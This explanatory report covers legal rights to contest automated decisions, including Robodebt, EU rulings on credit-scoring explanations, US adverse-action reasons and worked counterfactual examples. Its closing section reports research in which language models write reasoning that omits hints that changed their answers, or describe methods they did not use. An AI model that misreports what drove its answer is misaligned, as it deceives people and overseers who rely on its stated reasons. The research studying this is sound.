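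The rule's simplicity did help its critics. Welfare organisations, tribunal members and an academic lawyer could all say exactly what was wrong with it without needing the computer code. If a neural network had estimated each person's fortnightly income, they might have had to argue about error rates that only the government could measure. But the network's estimates would have been open to the same legal objection, that a guess about someone's income is not evidence of what they earned.

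### What a successful challenge requires

Disclosure helps only if it covers what the person disputes. Loomis had a lawyer, a hearing and a copy of the report, but he needed the formula to dispute how COMPAS had treated gender. The teachers needed the code and data. Most people with a Robodebt needed one sentence saying that the government had averaged their income, and perhaps an example like the one above. Disclosure does not always have to be fully public. A court could let an expert examine a trade secret in confidence, which would have helped Loomis more than a warning that the formula was secret.

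People also need to receive notice of a decision, because even a perfect explanation doesn't help them if it goes to an old address. The notice has to come early enough for them to question the decision before it takes effect. Amato found out about her debt after the government had collected it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have ample opportunity to question a proposed debt before the government starts to recover it.

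The burden of proof determines what happens when neither side has good evidence. A former waiter might have understood averaging completely and still owed the money because the restaurant had closed and the payslips were gone. Under the older procedure, the department would have had to ask the employer for records before claiming a debt. Putting the burden of proof back on the department would have protected the waiter better than any explanation of the formula.

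A challenge also needs a reviewer who is independent and whose decision counts. Houston's teachers had a right to a hearing, but Smith doubted that the hearing officer could really set aside a score that the district used to define ineffective teaching. The Australian tribunal rejected averaging, but its rulings did not change the policy. The Royal Commission therefore recommended publishing important first-level decisions and considering a body with the power to audit automated systems. It also wanted agencies to explain such systems in plain language and to open their rules and algorithms to independent experts.

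These protections do little for people who cannot afford to use them. The Federal Court noted in 2021 that many of those affected were vulnerable and had far less money and information than the government. It thought the class action would probably not have happened without a law firm that agreed to be paid only if it won. A right to an explanation, which European law grants in some cases, could have let Amato find out how the government had calculated her debt, but she would still have needed someone to take the case to court.

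## A refused phone contract and the EU right to an explanation

The leading European case on the right to an explanation began with a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend the contract because an automated assessment had found that the customer, called CK in the court papers, was not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in credit assessments.

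CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her how the automated decision worked. The company appealed, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to say more than it already had. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told CK it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal of a contract costing €10 a month.

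In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the company had broken the law. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing new. CK went to court again. This time the Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
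- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether European law required this much disclosure.

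### Why European law links explanations to challenges

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the person has explicitly consented or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

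Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that scholars disagreed about whether this was a full right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation only in its preamble.

The Court based its answer on the purpose of the information. People who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to contest it, so Article 15(1)(h) must give them "a genuine right to an explanation". Some legal scholars had already derived the right in the same way, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026).

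European law therefore accepts that people should be able to challenge some decisions, and that they need to know the reasons for those decisions to do so. This is a judgment about the law's purpose and doesn't show that people who are given reasons win more often.

### How a credit score became a decision

The operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had refused the contract. A credit bureau could once have argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only supplied a number. SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, argued this when someone who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated their score.

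The Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have had a gap. The bureau could have refused to explain because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

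A bureau's duty still depends on how another company uses its scores, which an applicant may find hard to prove. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA ruling also left open how much a bureau has to explain. The Court took up that question in CK's case, which it had suspended until it decided SCHUFA's.

### What the company has to explain

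The Court delivered its judgment in February 2025. Its reasoning on the content of an explanation went roughly as follows:

1. The word for "meaningful" differs between the official languages of the GDPR. In some it suggests that the information is useful or relevant, in others that it is important or easy to understand. These meanings complement each other.
2. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data it used.
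3. The explanation must be concise and in plain language. Handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this, and neither does a detailed description of every step.
4. A company cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is too complicated.

The Court added that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the company to say how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. It did not discuss this option at length. The company could say, for example, that CK would have got the contract if she had lived at her present address for two years longer. Such a statement is short, needs no mathematics and reveals little of the formula. It also gives her something to dispute if the company had recorded the wrong date. It is less reliable as advice, because it may stop being true if her other details change in the meantime, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms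 to the Real World* (2026) warns.

The judgment allows a company to keep an opaque model if it can explain the results. But the explanation has to be faithful to what the company "actually applied", and this is much easier to guarantee when people can read the model's calculation.

CK's case shows why faithfulness matters. "Equal weighting" was an understandable explanation, but it apparently did not describe how she had come to be refused. The Court said that if the company had used a different profile from the one it sent her, she was entitled to see that profile and to have the difference explained.

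### Who decides about trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

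This would have helped Loomis, whose judges never learned how COMPAS worked. The Houston teachers obtained more, because the American judge thought people who could lose their jobs needed the means to recalculate their scores. The EU judgment guarantees CK an account she can understand, but not the formula and comparison scores that the Vienna expert thought she needed to verify it.

*Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR* criticises the judgment, arguing that people cannot independently assess a system without technical details and that the balancing procedure is burdensome. The complaint about the procedure is convincing, because CK had won a final ruling in 2019 and was still waiting for the information when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. The force of the complaint about technical details depends on how active the authorities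 are. An official who has the formula could check whether the company's explanation matches it, probably better than most applicants could, but the judgment requires the official only to decide how much to disclose.

National courts are still working out how much detail people should get. According to Górski, before 2025 an appeal court in Amsterdam required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors across all cases, and an Austrian court took a similar view. General weights can mislead an applicant, because income might count for half of a score on average even though that applicant's refusal depended mainly on credit history.

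Germany's highest civil court was due to rule on 21 October 2026 in four cases about what SCHUFA must disclose (Janal, 2026, *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*). The court rejected SCHUFA's general claim of trade secrecy and said the company must explain how it weighs each type of data, according to Rijo (2026) in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. It also criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. A court in Dresden must now rehear the four cases, so the practical limits of disclosure remain unsettled.

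### Two newer rights in European law

The GDPR right does not cover some decisions in which a person takes a real part. Suppose a bank employee looks at an applicant's score, payslips and savings, and often overrules the score. The bank may not be drawing strongly on the score, and if it isn't, the applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive covers this applicant, because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the final decision. It also lets the applicant ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. CK herself might not have benefited, because an ordinary phone contract is a service contract and probably not a credit agreement.

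The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment and insurance. According to *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, a GDPR explanation concerns the logic of the system, while an Article 86 explanation should show why a human decided to rely on its output. The latter should be easier to understand, but no court has yet interpreted the article.

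| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Decisions with significant effects that use a listed high-risk system |
| Person can learn | The logic, significance and expected consequences | The logic and risks, and their effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
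| Person can also | Ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision | Ask for human intervention, express a view and request a review | Use other legal routes; the article itself creates no right to a review |

The rights also take effect at different times. EU countries had until November 2025 to write the Consumer Credit Directive into national law, and its rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), so there has been almost no time to see how lenders respond.

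Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since delayed other duties connected with high-risk systems. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when organisations using these systems must begin their checks. Article 86 is in a different chapter, in a section on remedies, so a delay to those duties would not automatically postpone it.

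Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it will not apply to consumer credit, which the directive covers. Article 86 is likely to have more effect in areas such as hiring, where a manager may choose among candidates ranked by a program. To request an explanation, a candidate would first have to know or suspect that the ranking had affected the decision. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* objects that people often want an explanation to find out whether it did.

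### The reasons American lenders must give

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot merely state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

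The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, as in these invented figures.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
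| Payment history | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 35 | 37 | 50 |

The applicant lost the most points on payment history (30) and length of credit history (20) when compared with people who narrowly passed, but on length of credit history (25) and use of the credit limit (15) when compared with everyone. A lender that gave two reasons would mention payment history only if it used the first comparison. Either notice would faithfully describe the same simple formula, so making the model interpretable does not determine which reasons the lender should give.

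The lender doesn't have to explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without stating how long would have been enough. The Act also gives applicants no general right to human review or to contest the refusal. They can dispute errors in their credit reports under a separate law, but this doesn't help if the lender's formula was unreasonable.

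The American rule is stronger than the GDPR in one respect, because the applicant does not have to show that the decision was automated. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders that they could not excuse inadequate reasons by saying their model was too complex to understand. Regulators can change such guidance, but only Congress can remove the duty to give reasons, because it is in the Act itself.

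### Whether explanation methods meet the legal duties

Lenders that use opaque models need a way to produce these reasons. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined what several areas of European and German law would require of such methods. Each area called for different properties, and existing methods did not fully satisfy any of them. The main weaknesses were that the explanations might be incorrect and lacked good estimates of how confident a reader should be in them. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect law with explanation methods fails to do so.

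Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to make the comparison more exact. They read Article 86 as requiring an explanation that names the features that influenced the result and no others, stays stable when the case changes slightly, and is short. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property, rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 1, averaged them within three categories, and then averaged the categories to get an overall score. The table gives scores calculated with their formula for four of the methods.

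| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Each feature's contribution to the result | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short rule that covers the case | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | Changes that would reverse the result | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple model of similar cases | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

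DiCE produces the type of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for CK. It scored well for faithfulness but got the lowest possible rating for stability, because running it again can produce a different set of changes. A lender could therefore tell an applicant one day that a higher income would have changed the result, and the next day that a smaller loan would have. Both statements might be true, but the lender could choose to leave out the one most likely to lead to a complaint.

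These scores are informed opinions, not measurements. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reading the literature. No applicant or judge saw any of the explanations. Averaging the scores is also a questionable model of the law, because a method can make up for poor stability by being brief, while a court might require both. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not guarantee compliance.

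Górski makes the more basic objection that even a correct list of contributions can leave applicants unable to act, because developers designed these methods to find faults in models. A customer who learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal still does not know whether the bank was allowed to consider age, or what to say in reply. Górski calls a system that satisfies transparency rules in this way a "regulatory fiction".

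He proposes a justification instead, in which the bank would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading from them to the refusal. He compares this with a court judgment, in which a judge who relies on an expert must do more than report that the expert has decided. *An uninterpretable right* similarly argues that showing how different data would change a result cannot establish that the decision was legitimate.

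Someone preparing a challenge would often find a justification more useful than an explanation. If a bank had to defend its use of age, the applicant could answer the defence without understanding the model. But the bank could write a respectable argument for a refusal that its model had reached on other grounds. Górski separates how a decision came about from how the bank defends it, so a persuasive justification need not be a faithful explanation. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs both, because the bank's stated reasons may be lawful even if the reasons that produced the refusal were not.

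## A refused loan: what an explanation can and cannot prove

Suppose a lender's model refuses Nora a loan, and the lender tells her that she would have got it if she had been in her present job for 18 months longer. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The Court of Justice suggested this type of explanation in CK's case. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that such statements can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and that a lender can produce them without explaining how its model works internally.

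### Finding the nearest approved application

Nora earns £30,000 a year, and the lender's file shows 12 months in her current job. Suppose the model uses only these two features. It gives one point for each £1,000 of income and half a point for each month in the job, and it approves applications that score at least 45. Nora scores 30 + 6 = 36.

Many different changes would bring her to 45. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest, so they need a way to compare pounds with months. They divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature varies among applicants. Suppose five past applicants earned £22,000, £26,000, £32,000, £38,000 and £50,000. The median is £32,000. The gaps between it and the five incomes are £10,000, £6,000, £0, £6,000 and £18,000, and the median of these gaps, £6,000, is the MAD. Suppose the MAD for time in the job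 is 24 months. The distance between Nora's application *x* and a changed application *x*′ is

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ.

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| £9,000 more income | 45 | 1.5 |
| 18 more months in the job | 45 | 0.75 |
| £4,500 more income and 9 more months | 45 | 1.125 |

The lender therefore tells Nora about the 18 months. This distance measure tends to select changes to only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

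With a complicated model, nobody can list the options like this. A program instead searches for the *x*′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the changed application, *y*′ is the target score of 45, and λ sets how much reaching the target matters. At λ = 0.01, the best compromise is about 10 extra months, which leaves Nora about 4 points short. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target, and at λ = 1 the answer is 17.9 months. As with DiCE, repeating the search may give different answers, which the lender can offer as alternatives.

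The answer depends heavily on how the lender measures distance. If it counted in thousands of pounds and in months, £9,000 would be a smaller change than 18 months, because 9 is less than 18. Wachter and colleagues had a worse problem when they trained a neural network to predict law students' grades. Before they rescaled the features, the search produced impossible changes, such as changing an earlier grade average to −1.6.

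### Advice for the next application

Recourse is what a person can change to get a better decision next time. If Nora asks for recourse, she accepts the refusal and wants to know how to get a loan later, whereas if she contests it, she argues that the lender should not have refused her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote, describes recourse as cooperative and contestability as adversarial, since a lender may prefer that applicants don't discover its mistakes.

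A true counterfactual can still be poor advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, illustrate this with the same two features. Suppose the lender had told Nora that £9,000 more income would be enough, and she found a new job paying £39,000. Her time in the job would fall to zero, her score would be 39, and the lender would refuse her again. If she stayed in her current job for another year and got a £3,000 rise, she would score 33 + 12 = 45 and get the loan, although she would have met neither of the lender's conditions. The explanation changes one feature and keeps the other fixed, which is often impossible in real life.

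The lender may also have replaced its model by the time Nora returns. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated condition within a set period.

Barocas and colleagues also worry that a lender could choose among true explanations to serve its own interest. Even to choose the most useful one for Nora, the lender would need to know whether she expects a pay rise or plans to change jobs, so it would have to collect more private information. The smallest change that would get her the loan may not involve the feature that counted most against her. An American notice of reasons is more likely to identify that feature.

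### Three ways to judge the refusal

Nora may believe that the refusal was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the decision the lender made from two others it could have made.

| Decision | What it depends on | Nora gets the loan if |
|---|---|---|
| The one the true outcome calls for | Whether Nora would repay, *y* | *y* = 1 |
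| The one her features warrant | The probability that someone with her true features repays, *p*(*x*) | *p*(*x*) > τ |
| The one the lender made | The model's estimate from the data on file, *p̂*(*x̃*) | *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ |

The threshold τ reflects how much risk the lender accepts. Suppose it is 80%. If 85% of people with Nora's features repay but the model estimates 72%, her features justified a loan and she has grounds to contest the refusal, even though she might default. If only 70% of such people repay, her features justified the refusal, even if she would have repaid.

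Freiesleben and colleagues judge the lender by its own standards. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender that takes its own threshold seriously has a reason to correct decisions that violate it. Their approach leaves out other objections Nora might have, such as that the threshold is too strict or that the model discriminates.

### Errors near the applicant

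Nora doesn't know the true probability *p*(*x*), so she can only compare the model's behaviour with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues pair each of three explanation methods with a rule of thumb, which they assume for the sake of argument is correct.

The rule for counterfactuals is that very similar people should get the same decision. Using real German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. At least one of these decisions looks wrong, but it could be the approval. They had deliberately used a poor model, a decision tree grown without limit. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time.

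LIME's linear formula shows roughly how each feature affects the model's estimates near an applicant. For the same German applicant, the weight for loan size was positive, as if asking for more money made a person safer to lend to. If the formula fits closely enough, the positive weight proves that some of the model's estimates near the applicant are inaccurate, but not that any decision is wrong, because an estimate of 90% leads to the same approval as one of 85%.

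Anchors are short rules that almost guarantee a decision among similar cases. For example, Nora's lender refuses everyone who earns less than £32,000 and has been in their job for under 24 months. Suppose Nora knows that everyone who earns at least £31,000 is a safe borrower. Then the lender is wrong to refuse the people under this rule who earn £31,000 or more. But Nora earns £30,000, so this doesn't show that it was wrong to refuse her. If she earned at least £31,000, she could show that the refusal was wrong without using the anchor.

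Freiesleben and colleagues use an invented lender to prove that these explanations are not enough. Each applicant has a single feature *x*, between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment. The lender approves applicants whose estimated probability is above 50%, but its model estimates that probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. In this example, Nora's *x* is 0.20.

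| Feature *x* | True probability | Model's estimate | Warranted decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Nora) | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.74 | 74% | 52% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Approve | Refuse |

A counterfactual would show that Nora would have got the loan at 0.26. The lender was right to refuse her, and the error close to her is the approval at 0.26. The person at 0.80 is just as close to an approval, at 0.74, but was wrongly refused. The rule about similar people can't distinguish the two cases. At 0.60, LIME would show that a higher *x* lowers the estimate. A higher *x* actually makes repayment more likely, but the decision there is still correct.

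### What an explanation implies about other cases

Nora might at least hope to learn how the lender treats people like her. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied when this is possible. They start with all the models the lender might be using, as far as Nora knows, and keep those that give her the result she got. They then remove every model that is inconsistent with the explanation. The explanation is informative if this rules out at least one pattern of results for other applicants that was possible before.

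| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how fast the score changes with each feature | Smooth models that can vary arbitrarily quickly | The gradient has a known size limit and can change only gradually |
| SHAP: each feature's contribution | Decision trees of any depth | The trees have a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | The trees have a known maximum depth, or the anchor has no exceptions |
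| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | Trees of any depth and smooth models | The trees have a known maximum depth, or no closer counterfactual exists |

A sufficiently complicated model could approve Nora at exactly 30 months and refuse her at 29 and 31. If she knew that 30 months was the nearest change that would work, she would also know that the lender would refuse every application closer to her own. But the usual search methods don't guarantee that the change they find is the nearest one. No number of further explanations of the same kind would help, because a complicated enough model could be consistent with all of them and still approve or refuse any other application.

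This standard is strict because it counts only what Nora could rule out with certainty, and a real lender's model is unlikely to be so erratic. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models very improbable. They accept that uninformative explanations can help with exploring data or finding bugs. A lender could make its explanations more informative by also telling applicants how complex its model is.

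The result is more damaging to recourse than to a challenge. When Nora reapplies in 18 months, other facts about her will probably have changed too, so she needs the model to treat similar applications similarly. To contest the refusal, she may only need to know how one specific change to her application affects the model's output.

### Evidence against the refusal itself

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: incorrect data, relevant facts that the model did not use, and disagreement among equally good models.

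Suppose Nora has been in her job for 30 months, but the lender's file counts only the months since her last promotion. With the correct figure, she scores 45. If she can prove how long she has been in the job, the lender can reject her challenge only by doubting its own model. She would need to see the data the lender used, as did the people whose incomes Robodebt had averaged, and someone would have to rerun the model with the correct figure.

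The counterfactual exposed this mistake only by luck. When the lender told Nora that she needed 18 more months, she could see that she already had them. If the lender had told her instead that she needed £9,000 more income, she would not have noticed the mistake. Huang and Grote therefore think it is easier and more reliable for a lender to ask applicants to check their whole record. Wachter and colleagues see more use for counterfactuals when a file is too large to check, because a counterfactual points the applicant to data that affected the decision.

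Now suppose the file is correct, but Nora has paid her rent on time for six years and the model does not consider rent. If enough people with her income, time in the job and rent history repay their loans, the lender should reverse the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that decisions should consider all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that a lender whose probabilities are exactly right will, on average, make no more errors after adding a feature.

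The proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for every threshold. Suppose the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 85% of a group would repay. It approves the whole group and misjudges 15% of them. A new feature then splits the group into equal halves with repayment rates of 95% and 75%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and misjudges 40% of the whole group. It may still be better off, because a default usually costs more than a lost customer. In practice, the lender will probably have no estimate of how much Nora's rent history matters, so she will have to persuade someone there that her history is enough.

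The third kind of evidence comes from arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers a program starts with. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 38 approve Nora while 62 refuse her. If her features warrant approval, 62 models are wrong about her. If they warrant refusal, 38 are wrong. At least 38 models are wrong in either case, so the estimated lower bound on the chance of error is

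min(0.38, 0.62) = 0.38.

This estimate assumes that:

- the data about Nora are correct;
- the model the lender used is a random draw from the same training process, with no good reason to think it better than the others;
- the 100 models are a representative sample of what that process could produce.

Small samples underestimate the bound on average. If the process is equally likely to produce a model that approves Nora's loan or one that refuses it, the true bound is 0.5, but two models will agree half the time and give an estimate of zero.

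The 0.38 is the lowest possible chance that this way of building models produces one that is wrong about Nora, before anyone knows which model the lender will get. It is not the probability that her refusal was wrong. The lender could reply that most of the models refuse her. If all 100 refused her, the bound would be zero, even though they could all be wrong. Disagreement among the models therefore seems a stronger reason for a person to re-examine her application than for the lender to approve it.

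### Enough evidence for a review

Huang and Grote ask for less than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They define contestability by the evidence needed to trigger a review, rather than the evidence needed to overturn a decision. The German applicant who would have got a slightly larger loan might meet this standard. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can start a challenge, but point out that most models make errors somewhere. If every such error justified a review, a lender might have to review a large share of its refusals.

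Counterfactuals are more powerful when the complaint is discrimination. Suppose the model also uses ethnicity, and Nora would have got the loan if she had been white, with the rest of her application unchanged. This is evidence about her own refusal, and it doesn't depend on whether she would have repaid. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to use this counterfactual even if 18 more months in her job would be a smaller change by the lender's measure.

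In Wachter and colleagues' law-school experiment, two of the five example students were Black. For both, the smallest set of changes that gave an average predicted grade included changing their race to white. The researchers warn that such a result does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, and that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The lender's explanation about Nora's time in the job therefore doesn't rule out discrimination.

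A single test that changes Nora's ethnicity would not rule out discrimination. A model might refuse her if she were a white woman or a man of her own ethnicity, but approve her if she were a white man. With three protected characteristics that each have one alternative, there are seven combinations to try, and with five there are 31. Changing her ethnicity will also have no effect if the model uses her postcode as a stand-in for it.

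Sometimes the counterfactual is only the first step in the argument. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case concerned employers' use of personality tests. Behm had to show that a better test result would have led to an interview, that the result was connected to the disorder, and that the disorder did not matter for the work.

Because the lender cannot know which counterfactual an applicant needs, Huang and Grote propose letting applicants choose a limited number of changes to their data and test them on the model. Nora could try her correct employment dates, then a different ethnicity, then both. A case worker who knew the law and the model could help her choose and suggest changes she would not have thought to try.

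Lenders have to limit queries because the answers can reveal the model or private information about other people. If Nora's lender returned exact scores, someone could work out its two-feature formula from three well-chosen queries. Real models are harder to copy, but Barocas and colleagues warn that people who can explore enough changes will eventually expose the model. Case workers would also be expensive, and Huang and Grote do not try to settle how much cost is acceptable.

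Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, also proposes a right to test decisions with changed inputs, which people could use before going to court. Stewart reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In the disputes that had ended, people with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 93% of cases (101 of 109), compared with 9% (1 of 11) for people with no access.

Stewart cautions that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and does not show that access causes success. Stewart's classification of the cases, which no second person checked, may also have widened the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, so a strong argument could itself count as access.

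Full access to evidence also did not help the people who brought six cases against online platforms. They lost because American law shields platforms from liability. Similarly, Nora could prove that her employment dates were wrong and still find that the lender has no appeal procedure or never corrects her file.

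## Written reasons from language models, and whether people appeal

A counterfactual shows Nora what would have changed the decision, but it does not give her an argument to answer. A language model can write one, and some courts already use models for this kind of work. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes INACIA, a Brazilian system that sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and gives specific reasons for each choice. In a Dutch pilot, language models help judges write criminal verdicts. Such text looks like the chain of reasons a person needs to challenge a decision, but it may not describe what led to that decision.

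### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, a program picks one, and the model runs again on the longer text. Developers can have it write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for what the model writes next, so writing the steps can help it reach answers it would otherwise miss.

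However, developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a model can reach the answer without following its written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that the design of the networks contributes to this mismatch, because many parts of a network work on a problem at once, whereas a text can present only one line of argument. In one experiment they describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised results for numbers of about that size. When researchers asked how, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

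The written steps may also contain mistakes that don't affect the answer. In another of their examples, a model gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in a later step without noting the change. A reader who spotted the 16 would have found a real error in the text, but correcting it would not change the answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model could probably refuse a simple loan application without writing out any reasoning first, so the reasons it writes for a refusal deserve more suspicion than the steps it writes to solve a hard mathematical problem.

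### Slipping a hint into the question

Nobody has a full list of what caused a model's answer, so researchers test its stated reasoning by adding one cause themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts whose example questions all had the correct answer in the same position, such as option B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for the wrong answers.

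Chen and colleagues applied the idea to newer models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer.
4. Count how many of these have reasoning that admits the hint's influence.

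The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = switches with an admission / all switches.

If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the reasoning mentions its influence in 10 of those 40 cases, the rate is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 25%, and DeepSeek-R1's was 39%. Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned in training to exploit hints more often. These models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

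Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and another language model, acting as judge, found an admission in 69.7% of them. The rate varied with the hint and across models, from 39.7% to 89.9%.

| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Share with an admission |
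|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A label attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models' written reasons least often mentioned the two influences that are most likely to occur in an office. For example, a lender's file might contain a manager's opinion of an applicant, or a record that the same system refused them last year.

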